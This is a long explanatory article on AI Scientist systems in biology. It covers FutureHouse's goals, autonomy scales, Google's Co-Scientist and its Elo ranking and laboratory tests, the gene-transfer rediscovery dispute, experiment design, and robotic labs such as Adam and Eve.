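# AI Scientists: automating the research loop, beginning with biology, and the claimed tenfold to hundredfold speedups

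## What an AI Scientist is, and what was proposed in 2023

An AI Scientist is a computer system that carries out most of a research project itself, from a general question to a written-up finding. It repeats a cycle called the research loop: read what others have found, form a hypothesis, test it in an experiment, analyse the result and revise the hypothesis. Most current attempts use agents, which are language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots, trained on very large amounts of text) that plan several steps, use tools such as search or code, and act on the results.

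The ambition to automate science is older than language models. Ross King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces it to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that worked out molecular structures from chemical measurements. King's group later built Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. According to FutureHouse's *What is an AI Scientist?*, in the 1980s the phrase "AI scientist" meant a person who worked on AI, and it came to mean a machine that does science only around 2008.

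In *Nobel Turing Challenge*, the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano (2021) proposed developing AI Scientists that could do research autonomously, make major discoveries "and win a Nobel Prize by 2050". Such a system must do research at scale with a high degree of autonomy, and it must also choose its own topics strategically and explain in publications why the work matters. The prize symbolises the level of discovery, and a single lucky discovery would not be enough because Kitano wanted a continuous flow. Rediscovering a result that people had already found, but that the AI had not been shown, would not be enough either. King, who helps to organise the challenge, considers progress ahead of schedule.

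### The founding statement

FutureHouse is a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco. Sam Rodriques, a physicist and bioengineer, and Andrew White, who had worked on language models in chemistry, founded it in 2023 with backing from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In *Announcing FutureHouse*, published on 1 November 2023, Rodriques (2023) set a ten-year goal of building "semi-autonomous AIs for scientific research", beginning with biology for the sake of medicine, food and climate.

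The argument starts from a claimed shortage of human effort. Rodriques wrote that biologists can now test tens or hundreds of thousands of hypotheses in a single experiment and design thousands of proteins by computer in parallel. But nobody, he argued, has time to think up tens of thousands of separate hypotheses or read the thousands of biology papers that come out each day. He counted effort as a bottleneck alongside data and computing power, but offered no measurement of how much each one holds biology back. White (2026), in *Automating Scientific Discovery at Scale*, has since pointed to rising numbers of papers and to the price of sequencing a human genome, now about $200. Those figures show that material is piling up, but not that reading it faster would produce more discoveries.

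AI Scientists were supposed to remove this bottleneck. Rodriques expected that within ten years they would let every human scientist "perform 10x or 100x more experiments and analyses than they can today". He called this vertical scaling. He also described lateral scaling, in which many more people would get access to science and the disciplines that derive from it.

The claim concerns throughput, which is how many experiments or analyses a scientist completes in a given time. Throughput differs from cycle time, which is how long one pass of the loop takes. A laboratory that grows a hundred cell cultures side by side has a hundred times the throughput of a laboratory that grows one, but it waits just as long for the cells. Neither throughput nor cycle time measures the number of discoveries. A speedup is a ratio of two rates or two times, so it is meaningful only if one specifies what is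 measured and whose work it is compared with. Rodriques specified the comparison (a scientist in 2023) but not how to count an experiment or an analysis, and the two figures in "10x or 100x" differ by a factor of ten.

Three working hypotheses lay behind the plan. Rodriques believed that developers could already build all the key components of an AI Scientist, because scientific knowledge exists in language and language models had arrived. "Natural language is the real language of science," he told Winn in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*. King agrees about the components and thinks the remaining problem is integrating them, but disagrees about language. Because statements in ordinary English can be ambiguous or inconsistent, King wants scientific knowledge in formal languages such as logic, mathematics and computer programs, which a machine can check. Rodriques's approach can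 use the published literature as it stands, while King's needs a person or program to translate it first.

Rodriques also thought that nobody could build an AI Scientist without human scientists taking part. A program can learn Go or StarCraft by playing because those games have rules and a way to win, but science has neither, and working scientists are "the closest thing we have to ground truth". FutureHouse therefore planned its own wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments on cells, molecules or organisms, where researchers would pursue real projects with the AI's help. Kitano had noticed the same difference between games and science, and added that testing a hypothesis costs far more than evaluating a position on a board. He proposed more automation, enough to generate and test hypotheses exhaustively without first guessing which ones would matter.

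The remaining hypothesis was that an AI Scientist is a step towards "more capable and better-aligned general intelligences". Rodriques reasoned that forming a model of the world and updating it under uncertainty is central to human thought, and that biology is a good place to test for this ability because so much is unknown that a system cannot simply have been fitted to the answers. This reasoning supports "more capable", but Rodriques gave no argument for "better-aligned".

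To measure progress, FutureHouse kept a "Challenge Book" of tasks that an AI Scientist should be able to do. Some were routine, such as designing primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts, to insert the gene for a red fluorescent protein into a given ring of DNA. Others involved diagnosis, such as answering "This cell isn't clustering with the other cells in my dataset. Why not?" Rodriques wrote that no AI system of the time could complete even the simplest tasks, but he was optimistic because of recent work such as ChemCrow, an agent that designs and carries out chemical reactions.

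### Two years later

By March 2025, FutureHouse's software had enabled openly available models to exceed human level at literature research and at reasoning about DNA constructs, Duoto reported in *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*. These skills are roughly what the primer task, at the easier end of the book, requires. White compared one of the literature tests to trivia and said that FutureHouse wanted to judge itself over five years by novel discoveries. In the same interview, Rodriques said that people still designed and performed most of the organisation's experiments.

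Two larger systems followed in 2025: Robin in May, which proposed drug candidates for an eye disease and analysed the laboratory tests of them, and Kosmos in November, which searches datasets for new findings. On 5 November 2025, Rodriques and White (2025), in *Announcing Edison Scientific*, recalled expecting even semi-autonomous research agents to take ten years. Instead they had "made more progress than we had ever thought possible", and the vision of 2023 now felt "immediately within reach".

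They wrote this while launching a company, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat. The company, Edison Scientific, is a for-profit spinout of FutureHouse that develops and sells the AI Scientist. Senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had enquired about the agents, and Rodriques and White did not think philanthropic money should pay for billing systems and customer support. Some of FutureHouse's staff moved to Edison. The two founders planned to run both organisations for the time being, with controls on conflicts of interest, and FutureHouse would continue basic research in biology. FutureHouse now describes the two as independent organisations that share office space, and it has access to Edison's technology. According to White, Edison had 50 employees and $70 million in seed financing by April 2026.

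Progress was also uneven, as Rodriques had predicted. He had told Duoto that AI would match human cognition well before robots matched human senses, and gave the example of a biologist who tilts a tube towards the light to see what is in it.

### Four layers and a definition

FutureHouse divides the automation of science into four layers:

- At the top is the human, who supplies a quest, such as working out how the brain works or gaining the ability to deliver any gene to any cell in the body.
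- Below that is the AI Scientist. It keeps a world model, meaning a structured, updated record of what it has found so far, draws hypotheses from it, and revises it as new data come in.
- AI science assistants are agents for specific jobs, for example finding every published example of some effect or analysing one kind of cell data.
- AI tools make predictions or act on the world. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, belongs here, and so do laboratory experiments.

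A chatbot with a literature search may be useful, but it is therefore an assistant. White defines an AI Scientist more strictly than most uses of the term do. Given only "a general direction of discovery", the system must produce experimental results, an analysis and a paper on a novel discovery, "one that could pass peer review in a specific domain". FutureHouse says, "No system has fully cleared it yet, including ours."

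White has not kept to this. In a talk in April 2026, he described an AI Scientist as autonomous, long-running and able to execute experiments, and gave Kosmos as an example. But as Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kosmos*, a scientist has to give the system a dataset as well as an objective. Kosmos also does no laboratory work, so it fits White's description only if analysing existing data counts as an experiment.

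Peer review is also a weaker test than it sounds. Undark (2026) reported that three of four papers by Carl, an AI system for machine-learning research, were accepted by a conference whose reviewers did not know who had written them. People had contributed to those papers to varying degrees. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents* that a finished paper may still rest on a weak comparison, a run that nobody can reproduce or a result picked from many attempts. Reviewers who see only the manuscript will often miss these problems.

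King sorts systems by how much of the loop they integrate, and the boundaries fall in different places:

- An AI scientific assistant supports particular activities under close human direction.
- An agentic scientific system plans and runs research in many steps on a computer, but need not touch the physical world.
- A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain. King's early example is Eve, a robot that screened drugs.
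- An AI Scientist combines background knowledge, hypotheses, experimental design, execution, interpretation and revision.

The self-driving laboratory has no clear place among FutureHouse's layers. It may close the loop completely while optimising a reaction's yield, for example, without ever producing a hypothesis about why the yield rose. Robin, by contrast, reasons about mechanisms but cannot perform physical experiments, and King classes it as an agentic system. Only Adam, King's own robot, gets the top label in King's comparison table. This seems slightly inconsistent with King's written definition, which allows "physical or computational execution" of experiments and so should be open to a system that works entirely in software.

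### What "semi-autonomous" leaves to people

Rodriques did not define "semi-autonomous" in 2023. The clearest way to define it is to specify who does each step of the loop. The division of labour below is typical of recent systems in biology, though individual systems differ.

| Step | What it involves | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Name a question, a budget and limits | People |
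| Read the literature | Find and weigh what others have reported | The system |
| Choose a hypothesis | Propose candidates and rank them | The system, sometimes with a person making the final choice |
| Design the experiment | Pick an assay (a standard laboratory test that measures one property, such as how strongly a protein binds), the doses and the controls | The system proposes, people often approve |
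| Do the experiment | Handle cells, molecules or animals | People, or robots within a set domain |
| Analyse the results | Write and run code on the data | The system |
| Decide what to test next | Revise the hypothesis and propose a follow-up | The system proposes, people can overrule it |
| Check and write up | Confirm that the finding is true and new, and report it | The system drafts, people verify |

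Robin comes close to this pattern. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) state in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the system produced all the hypotheses, experiment choices, data analyses and main figures, while people did the physical experiments. This is a lab-in-the-loop, in which the AI uses laboratory results to choose the next experiment, whoever does the bench work. This arrangement does not by itself establish predictive validity, which is how well a result in a laboratory model predicts the result in patients.

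King grades autonomy from 0, an ordinary computational tool, to 5, a system that finds important problems and pursues them without human intervention. "Semi-autonomous" could describe several of these levels. At level 2, the system may propose hypotheses and experiments, but people repeatedly choose among them, approve them and transfer information between steps. At level 3, the system completes the research loop itself, but people fix the question and the set of actions it can take. At level 4, it runs a whole research programme within a broad domain, while people set goals, resources, ethical limits and review points. A system would need to be near level 4 to meet White's definition.

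*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) offers a more formal criterion. For an agent $A$, a run $\tau$ and a type of feedback loop $d$,

$$C_d(A,\tau)=\mathbb{I}\left[\mathrm{Loop}_d(A,\tau)\wedge H_d(\tau)=0\right]$$

Here $H_d$ is the number of mandatory human decision gates inside the loop, and $C_d$ equals 1 only if the agent completes the loop and that number is zero. The loops are nested, and the agent's level depends on the outermost loop it closes. A gate is an intervention that the ordinary workflow cannot continue without, so a compulsory check of the protocol before an instrument starts is a gate, but a scientist looking in out of curiosity is not. A technician who does exactly what the system asks is harder to classify, because the work stops without the technician, yet the technician decides nothing. Whether Robin closes its experimental loop depends on whether such a technician counts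 as a gate.

Most existing systems sit towards the lower end. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), which uses its own five-level scale, finds that AI assistance and human-verified AI work currently dominate. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems, mostly in computational research, and classed nine as closed-loop. Seven of the nine only re-ran steps mechanically, and another was supported only by its developers' claims. The only one with external validation inside the loop predates language-model agents. These counts are rough because the study's coders agreed less on autonomy than on which materials developers had released. In biomedicine, Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal".

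Some researchers would keep people in the loop even if the technology no longer required it. In Zitnik's closed loop, scientists still choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI keeps reviewing hypotheses against the results and records which hypothesis led to which result. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, likewise expect people to remain central to framing problems, judging results and taking responsibility for them. Kitano's challenge differs in requiring the machine to choose the topic. FutureHouse agrees with Zitnik here, since it puts a human quest at the top.

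## Reading the literature and choosing a hypothesis

Once people have set a goal, an AI Scientist has to find a hypothesis worth testing. Nearly all of this work involves text, which language models handle well. There are six steps:

1. Search for papers that may bear on the question.
2. Read the full papers, because an abstract often leaves out the doses, controls and failed conditions.
3. Find contradictions (two groups report opposite effects of the same gene) and gaps (nobody has tried the drug in this kind of cell).
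4. Propose hypotheses that would resolve a contradiction or fill a gap.
5. Check whether anyone has already tested each hypothesis.
6. Rank what remains, since a laboratory can usually test only a few.

Ranking is probably the hardest step. In a 2024 interview, Freethink's *Can we automate science?*, Rodriques conceded that language models "aren't very good at coming up with ideas right now", but expected them to overtake people by producing many more ideas. If a model can produce 100,000 ideas, he guessed, one of them might be Einstein's idea that the speed of light is the same for every observer, and the model could then analyse them all and find the one that works. This argument depends heavily on the model's ability to choose, because a brilliant idea doesn't help anyone if the model ranks it 60,000th.

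### Finding and citing passages

PaperQA2, which FutureHouse released in 2024, is an early example of a literature agent. It searches, looks at the results and searches again until it can answer the question. Agents of this kind typically split each paper into short passages and convert the passages and the question into lists of numbers, which are close together when two texts have similar meanings. A language model reads the closest passages, scores their relevance and summarises the useful ones. It then writes an answer from the best summaries, citing the source passage for each claim. Readers can check the citations, which makes errors easier to catch, but the model may still misread a passage, and the passage itself may be wrong.

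White told Duoto that in January 2023 the original PaperQA was only about half as good as people. Over about a year, better parsing of papers and better tools for finding open-access copies almost doubled its performance, without any breakthrough in the algorithm. By March 2025, FutureHouse's latest models scored 90% on LitQA, a set of about 250 hard questions on the biological literature, while professional biologists with doctorates scored about 67%. FutureHouse also had doctoral students and postdocs compare its system's articles with Wikipedia articles on the same topics, and on average they found more errors in Wikipedia.

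FutureHouse built variants for some of the later steps. ContraCrow looks for contradictory claims in the literature, and another version checks whether anyone has done something before. This is hard to check because a search can't find failed attempts that nobody wrote up. Rodriques has described the biomedical literature as "unreliable by omission".

Questions that require evidence from several papers have also proved much harder than LitQA. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers PaperArena, which tests whether agents can combine evidence across papers and use tools to parse, retrieve and compute. The best agent, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for experts with doctorates. Dividing the work among several agents typically added only two to four percentage points. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may well be smaller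 today. On AstaBench, which covers the whole research process in more than 2,400 problems, the best agent scored about 0.53 out of 1, at roughly $3.40 per problem. LABBench2, one of Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks*, has 15 sets of research tasks and tests more than reading. Edison last updated it in March 2026, when it covered nine models, so it provides little evidence about the newest ones.

### How Co-Scientist produces hypotheses

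Google's Co-Scientist attempts all six steps. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, described it in a February preprint, and Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, published the fuller account in *Nature* in May 2026. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language and can attach constraints, data or hundreds of papers. A Supervisor agent turns the goal into a plan and distributes the work among six specialised agents, all built on Gemini 2.0 with different instructions:

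- The Generation agent searches the web, reads papers and writes the first hypotheses. One of its methods is to simulate a debate among experts.
- The Reflection agent acts as a reviewer. It discards obviously flawed ideas, searches the literature to judge correctness and novelty, and then splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one separately.
- The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and maintains a league table.
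- The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, so that the system can remove duplicates and match close rivals.
- The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or deliberately departing from the leading ones. It never overwrites an old hypothesis, so a bad revision has to compete with the original.
- The Meta-review agent collects criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' instructions. This changes the system's behaviour during a run without retraining the model.

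Gottweis and colleagues removed components of Co-Scientist to see what each contributed, and the clearest result came from removing the search tool. They gave the Reflection agent ideas that had already been published, which should receive low novelty scores. The agent's average score was 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. So a model's memory is a poor guide to whether an idea is new. Even with search, Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers and can miss paywalled work and unpublished negative results.

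### A small tournament

Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses with Elo ratings, a method from chess. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points. For hypotheses $A$ and $B$ with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of $A$ and its new rating after a match are

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},\qquad R'_A=R_A+K(S_A-E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 if the judge prefers $A$ and 0 if it prefers $B$, and $K$ sets how far one match can move a rating. Beating a stronger opponent earns more points than beating a weaker one.

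Suppose a cancer cell line has stopped responding to a drug. Hypothesis A is that the cells pump the drug out, B is that the drug's target has mutated, and C is that the cells have switched to another growth pathway. A language model judges three matches, with $K=32$:

| Match | Winner | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1200.0 | 1200.0 | 1200.0 |
| A against B | A | 1216.0 | 1184.0 | 1200.0 |
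| A against C | C | 1199.3 | 1184.0 | 1216.7 |
| B against C | C | 1199.3 | 1169.5 | 1231.2 |

A had an expected score of 0.523 against C, so losing lowered its rating by $32\times0.523=16.7$ points. C finished first, and the final ratings imply a probability of about 59% that the judge would prefer C to B.

Now suppose that someone sequences the drug's target and finds the mutation, so B was right even though it ranked last. The formula uses no data from the cells. The only new information in each match is the judge's verdict, so the rating measures what the judge prefers. A thousand more matches would measure that preference more precisely without bringing the ranking any closer to the truth, and one hypothesis would come first even if all three were wrong.

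Google's main evidence that longer runs produce better ideas is that, across 203 research goals, hypotheses from later in a run had higher ratings than early ones. But the later hypotheses were written with the help of criticisms from the same tournament, so I expect the judge to rate them higher even if they were no truer. The preprint cautions that the system is rating its own work.

Some evidence suggests that the ratings track correctness when a question has a settled answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, Co-Scientist's top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time, according to Stanford HAI. The Reflection agent's reviews did less well at separating right answers from wrong ones on GPQA, scoring 0.651 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

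Human experts gave Co-Scientist only modest support. Gottweis and colleagues asked the biologists who had written 11 of the research goals to rank the output of four AI systems, without telling them which system had produced which output. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5. The biologists also gave it the highest ratings of the four for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

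### What happened in the laboratory

Google's collaborators also tested hypotheses in the lab, which is a much better check than rating them. They worked on acute myeloid leukaemia (a fast-growing blood cancer), liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver) and the spread of genes between bacteria.

| Goal | What they tested | What succeeded | Test system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for leukaemia | 5 drugs that experts chose after seeing the top 30 candidates | 3 reduced cell viability | Cell lines |
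| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence | 3 drugs that experts chose from the system's list | 1, called KIRA6 | Cell lines |
| Drug combinations for leukaemia | 7 combinations | Mostly synergy in one cell line, mixed results in the other | Cell lines |
| Targets for liver fibrosis | Drugs against 3 regulators of gene activity | 2 reduced scarring without toxicity | Human liver organoids, which are small lab-grown tissues |
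| How certain genes spread between bacteria | The top hypothesis, against unpublished results | It matched the main finding | Earlier experiments on bacteria and their viruses |

The leukaemia results are promising but early. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, halved the viability of most of the leukaemia cell lines at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. But an earlier trial in patients with relapsed leukaemia and a particular mutation had found limited benefit. Co-Scientist proposed giving the drug as part of first-line treatment instead, though nobody has shown that this would work better. Three successes out of five are also hard to interpret without knowing how well oncologists would have done on their own.

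KIRA6 is the more interesting case because the system was looking for something new. The drug was 18 times as potent against one leukaemia line, KG-1a, as against the non-leukaemic control cells (10 versus 180 nanomolar). But two of the other three leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, well above the concentration that harms the control cells, so KIRA6 is at best a lead for one subtype.

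One of the effective drugs in the liver work was vorinostat, which US regulators have already approved for a cancer. *Google AI* (2025), a sceptical blog post, reports the objection that people had already studied the drugs for liver fibrosis. If so, the organoid results may still be useful, but they are weaker evidence that the system can find something new.

People also made important choices. For the leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours reviewing candidates, and experts spent similar amounts of time on the other two studies. The scientists involved had the impression that the system did work that would otherwise take days or weeks, but they did not time a comparison group.

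### How much of the gene-transfer answer was already in print

The gene-transfer test drew the most attention and the sharpest dispute. It concerns stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's head holds its DNA, and its tail attaches to a bacterium and determines which bacteria it can enter. A cf-PICI can make its own head but no tail. José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London wanted to know how cf-PICIs still reach many species. Their experiments showed that the heads leave the cell without tails and then pick up loose tails from various phages.

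Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that validating a new AI hypothesis can take decades, so they gave Co-Scientist a question whose answer they already knew but had not yet published. This is a rediscovery test, which checks whether an AI can reach a result that people have found but that it has not seen. According to Horizons' *Large language models*, the system received the research question, the introduction and the list of references. After two days, its top hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of different phages.

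Critics pointed out that the material included a 2023 paper by Penadés's team on how these elements steal phage tails. A reader comment under Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025) quoted *New Scientist* on this point, and *Google AI* criticized the BBC's coverage for omitting it. Penadés replied that all the pieces had been published, but separately, and that the system had put them together. In 2023 his team still thought that the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell.

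Penadés's fuller account, in The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, supports parts of both positions. He said his group had wrongly assumed for years that whatever left the cell was already a complete, infective particle. Co-Scientist did not make that mistake, and it also suggested looking at the two proteins that determine which tails a head can bind. But Penadés said its output was "just the final picture." It did not explain how heads and tails meet, and it lacked many of the new concepts in the team's paper.

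The best evidence for Penadés's reply is a comparison described in *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, a blog post on microbial ecology. The researchers gave the same information to seven other AI systems, and none suggested that heads and tails interact. If the 2023 paper had revealed the answer, some of them should have found it. However, Co-Scientist ran for far longer than the others, and the comparison covered only one question. The post also observes that Co-Scientist's six proposals read less like hypotheses than like research directions, which are harder to get wrong.

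My reading would be too generous if it treated this as a success rate.

The researchers picked a single question to which they knew the answer, after the system's ideas on another problem had impressed Costa. The "10-year problem in two days" comparison is misleading because the ten years included the experiments, while the two days produced only a proposal. The test does support the claim that Co-Scientist can combine published findings in a way that specialists had missed. The system may also have produced something new. Penadés's group has started to investigate another of its suggestions, that the elements spread through direct contact between bacteria.

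### Can models recognise a good research idea?

A more direct test of ranking would compare a model's choices with those of experts over many pairs of ideas. With only 100 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 cases out of 20, so a model that agreed with the experts 60% of the time would be barely distinguishable from chance. The test would also measure agreement with experts' opinions rather than the ability to pick projects that succeed.

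The value of Rodriques's 100,000 ideas depends on whether models can choose well, which is an open question. If a model's preferences among plausible proposals are close to random, generating more proposals mostly creates more work for whoever has to choose.

### Letting scientists steer

One response is to let people choose the hypotheses and leave the rest to the system. In *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposes hypotheses based on the findings so far, and a scientist selects, edits or replaces them. Before deciding, the scientist can question an audit agent, which has access to the complete record of code, data and reasoning. The system then investigates the chosen hypothesis without supervision and returns a report. It can also run autonomously, pursuing its own proposals.

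In autonomous mode, DiscoveryAgent classified variable stars, which change in brightness, with a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the seven types of star) of 86.2%, compared with 83.6% for models using features that experts had designed. Kosmos reached 85.1%, and its difference from DiscoveryAgent is small enough to be chance. With a scientist steering, DiscoveryAgent built a model that predicts how mutations affect proteins, and only one of 106 existing methods did better on the same benchmark. The steered system also beat an autonomous run. This suggests that steering helps, but runs of the same system can differ by luck, so a convincing test would need many runs of each kind.

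Both tasks have a numerical score that quickly reveals a bad idea. Choosing hypotheses automatically makes most sense in such cases, because testing a poor one uses some computing time and the score then corrects the ranking. Expert judgement is worth much more when each test takes months of laboratory work. Queen and colleagues also cite studies in which ideas from language models proved less novel when carried out than they had first looked, and in which repeated requests produced similar ideas.

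But experts can share the same mistaken belief for years, as Penadés's group did about the tails. A scientist who rejects every proposal that conflicts with the field's assumptions would lose one of the main benefits of asking a machine. A sensible compromise is to let experts choose most of the experiments but reserve a few cheap ones for highly ranked hypotheses they find implausible. We can't tell from Google's laboratory studies how well this would work, because experts selected the drugs and targets that were tested.

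## Designing experiments and getting them done

Choosing a hypothesis leaves most of the practical decisions open. Suppose an AI Scientist proposes that yeast cells resist caffeine better when they contain less arginine, an amino acid. To test this, someone has to decide how to change the arginine level, how to measure resistance, what to compare the result with and how many times to repeat the measurement. A person or a robot then has to run the experiment.

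### From hypothesis to protocol

The arginine hypothesis comes from *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, a study by Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They write each hypothesis as $A \rightarrow B$, where $A$ is a change the laboratory can make and $B$ is something it can measure. They could easily add arginine but not remove it, so they tested the reverse prediction, that extra arginine makes caffeine more harmful. They measured growth by tracking how cloudy each yeast culture became over 20 hours.

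A culture that received both arginine and caffeine tells us little by itself, because arginine might slow growth without any caffeine. The experiment therefore also needs cultures with neither substance, with caffeine alone and with arginine alone. The core of the statistical model is

$$\log G=\beta_0+\beta_T T+\beta_C C+\beta_{TC}\,T C$$

Here $G$ is total growth, $T$ is 1 if the culture received caffeine and 0 if it did not, and $C$ is the concentration of added arginine. The hypothesis concerns only $\beta_{TC}$, the effect of combining caffeine and arginine beyond their separate effects. The system also ran a negative control with an amino acid that its data did not link to caffeine resistance. If that amino acid has the same effect, the result isn't specific to arginine.

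Controls can change a result a lot. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes agents that design aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that stick to a chosen protein. Some strands stuck to the test material instead. When a control test removed them, the hit rate against the protein myoglobin fell from 10.2% to 3.7%. Better designs raised it to 33.5% in the next round.

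The number of replicates depends on how noisy the assay is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs roughly

$$n\approx16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

replicates, where $s$ is the standard deviation between replicates. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report that protein yields in supposedly identical wells at first varied by more than 40% of their average. After staff improved the procedure, the typical figure was 17%. Detecting a 20% difference in yield would take about 64 replicates per mixture at 40% and about 12 at 17%. Smith and colleagues used four, which is enough to detect differences of about 34%. This is reasonable for a first screen, but the best of several thousand noisy results will often be a lucky one, so the winners need a second test.

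Next, the plan has to become a protocol. A technician can work from a paragraph, but a robot needs exact volumes and positions in a fixed format. Software can check such a file before the robot runs it, which prevents what OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls "paper experiments", plans that look plausible in text but no robot could carry out. These checks are better at catching impossible volumes than pointless experiments. The available materials also limit the plan. For one follow-up test, the Chalmers system used the highest-ranked compound that the laboratory had in stock.

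The conditions in an experiment can drift from the plan while it runs. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the conditions the software commanded, those the laboratory realised and those the instruments observed. For example, Smith and colleagues planned to incubate their reactions for 20 hours, but some stayed in the incubator for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. Software that assumed 20 hours might attribute the extra protein from a longer incubation to a better recipe.

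Recovering from a failure also requires knowing what failed. In the aptamer study, none of the 167 first-round designs against the protein thrombin bound, because the section of each strand used for copying stuck to the section meant to bind the protein. A system that recorded the designs as 167 bad binding sequences would have misidentified the cause. The next two rounds had hit rates of 26.0% and 42.1%. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) likewise concludes that laboratory automation rarely works on the first attempt, because lost samples, inefficient reactions and failed steps require repeated adjustment.

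### People, contract laboratories and robots

The simplest arrangement is for people to follow the AI's plan, as they did for Robin. People can switch between very different tasks without reprogramming and can often fix a problem when they see it. But they are slow at large numbers of repetitive steps, and they may never record small differences in how they work.

A contract laboratory makes and tests samples for a fee. Adaptyv, a Swiss company, accepts protein sequences through a website or directly from an AI agent. Its robots make the proteins and measure how strongly they bind. The company estimates that a researcher could run a complete design campaign in a few weeks for a couple of thousand dollars, including computing and AI. Twist Bioscience says in *Anthropic designed. Twist delivered* that it returned data on 1,260 proteins in under 21 days. These are the companies' own promotional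 figures, though they seem plausible for standard tests. The customer avoids building a laboratory but can order only what the firm offers, and usually learns about a problem after the batch is finished.

A laboratory with its own robots can test hundreds of conditions at once and feed the results straight into the next round. People must first program and supply it, and a new kind of experiment may require new equipment. Smith and colleagues report that materials, not staff, account for most of the running costs of such laboratories.

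| | Time | Flexibility | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People following the AI's plan | Quick to start, slow for large numbers | High | Slips and unrecorded differences between workers |
| Contract laboratory | Typically weeks per batch | Limited to the tests on offer | The firm checks quality, but the customer may miss problems at the bench |
| In-house robots | Long set-up, then fast repetition | Low outside the programmed tasks | Can repeat one mistake across a whole batch, and jams stop the work |

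These options overlap, because many contract laboratories use robots and every robotic laboratory has staff. A sensible default is to use people for unfamiliar experiments and robots for assays that will run thousands of times.

### Adam and Eve

Robots were testing hypotheses long before language models could write a protocol. Ross King's group described one such system, Adam, in 2004 and again in 2009. Adam studied what individual genes do in baker's yeast. King explains that it stored its background knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

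For example, suppose two genes are equally likely to be the one that produces a certain enzyme. An experiment would give a positive result 90% of the time if the first gene is responsible and 20% if the second is. A positive result raises the probability that the first gene is responsible from 50% to $0.9/(0.9+0.2)$, or about 82%. If both hypotheses predicted the same result, the experiment would leave the probabilities at 50% and waste the materials.

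King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) also describes Adam as the first published closed-loop system that designed and ran experiments to test hypotheses. However, Brunnsåker and colleagues, who include King, write that robots of Adam's generation worked in tightly controlled experimental spaces and collected only a few kinds of data.

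Eve, which King's group described in 2015, searched for drugs against neglected tropical diseases. It screened a library of compounds, retested the apparent hits, learned how chemical structure related to activity and used this to choose more compounds to test. Xu and colleagues note that the argument for choosing compounds this way was based on econometric modelling, which suggested it would do better than standard screening.

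### The Chalmers yeast study

Eve is still in use. The Chalmers group has updated it with language models and automated reasoning, as Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports. The new system generates hypotheses mostly without a language model, in these steps:

1. A program searches about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical patterns. One pattern picks out strains that lithium harms unusually easily.
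2. A statistical model links the patterns to measured amino acid levels. The lithium pattern goes with low arginine, which suggests that extra arginine might protect cells from lithium. This step produced 1,933 hypotheses.
3. The system picks the hypothesis with the strongest link for each amino acid, and a negative control.
4. Language-model agents write several experimental plans, choose the best and convert it into a file that machines can read. If the file fails a check, the agent rewrites it up to three times. All the agents used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.
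5. Robots fill the plates, grow the yeast and prepare samples for an instrument that measures the chemicals inside the cells.
6. Software analyses the data and stores everything, including failed hypotheses, in a database.

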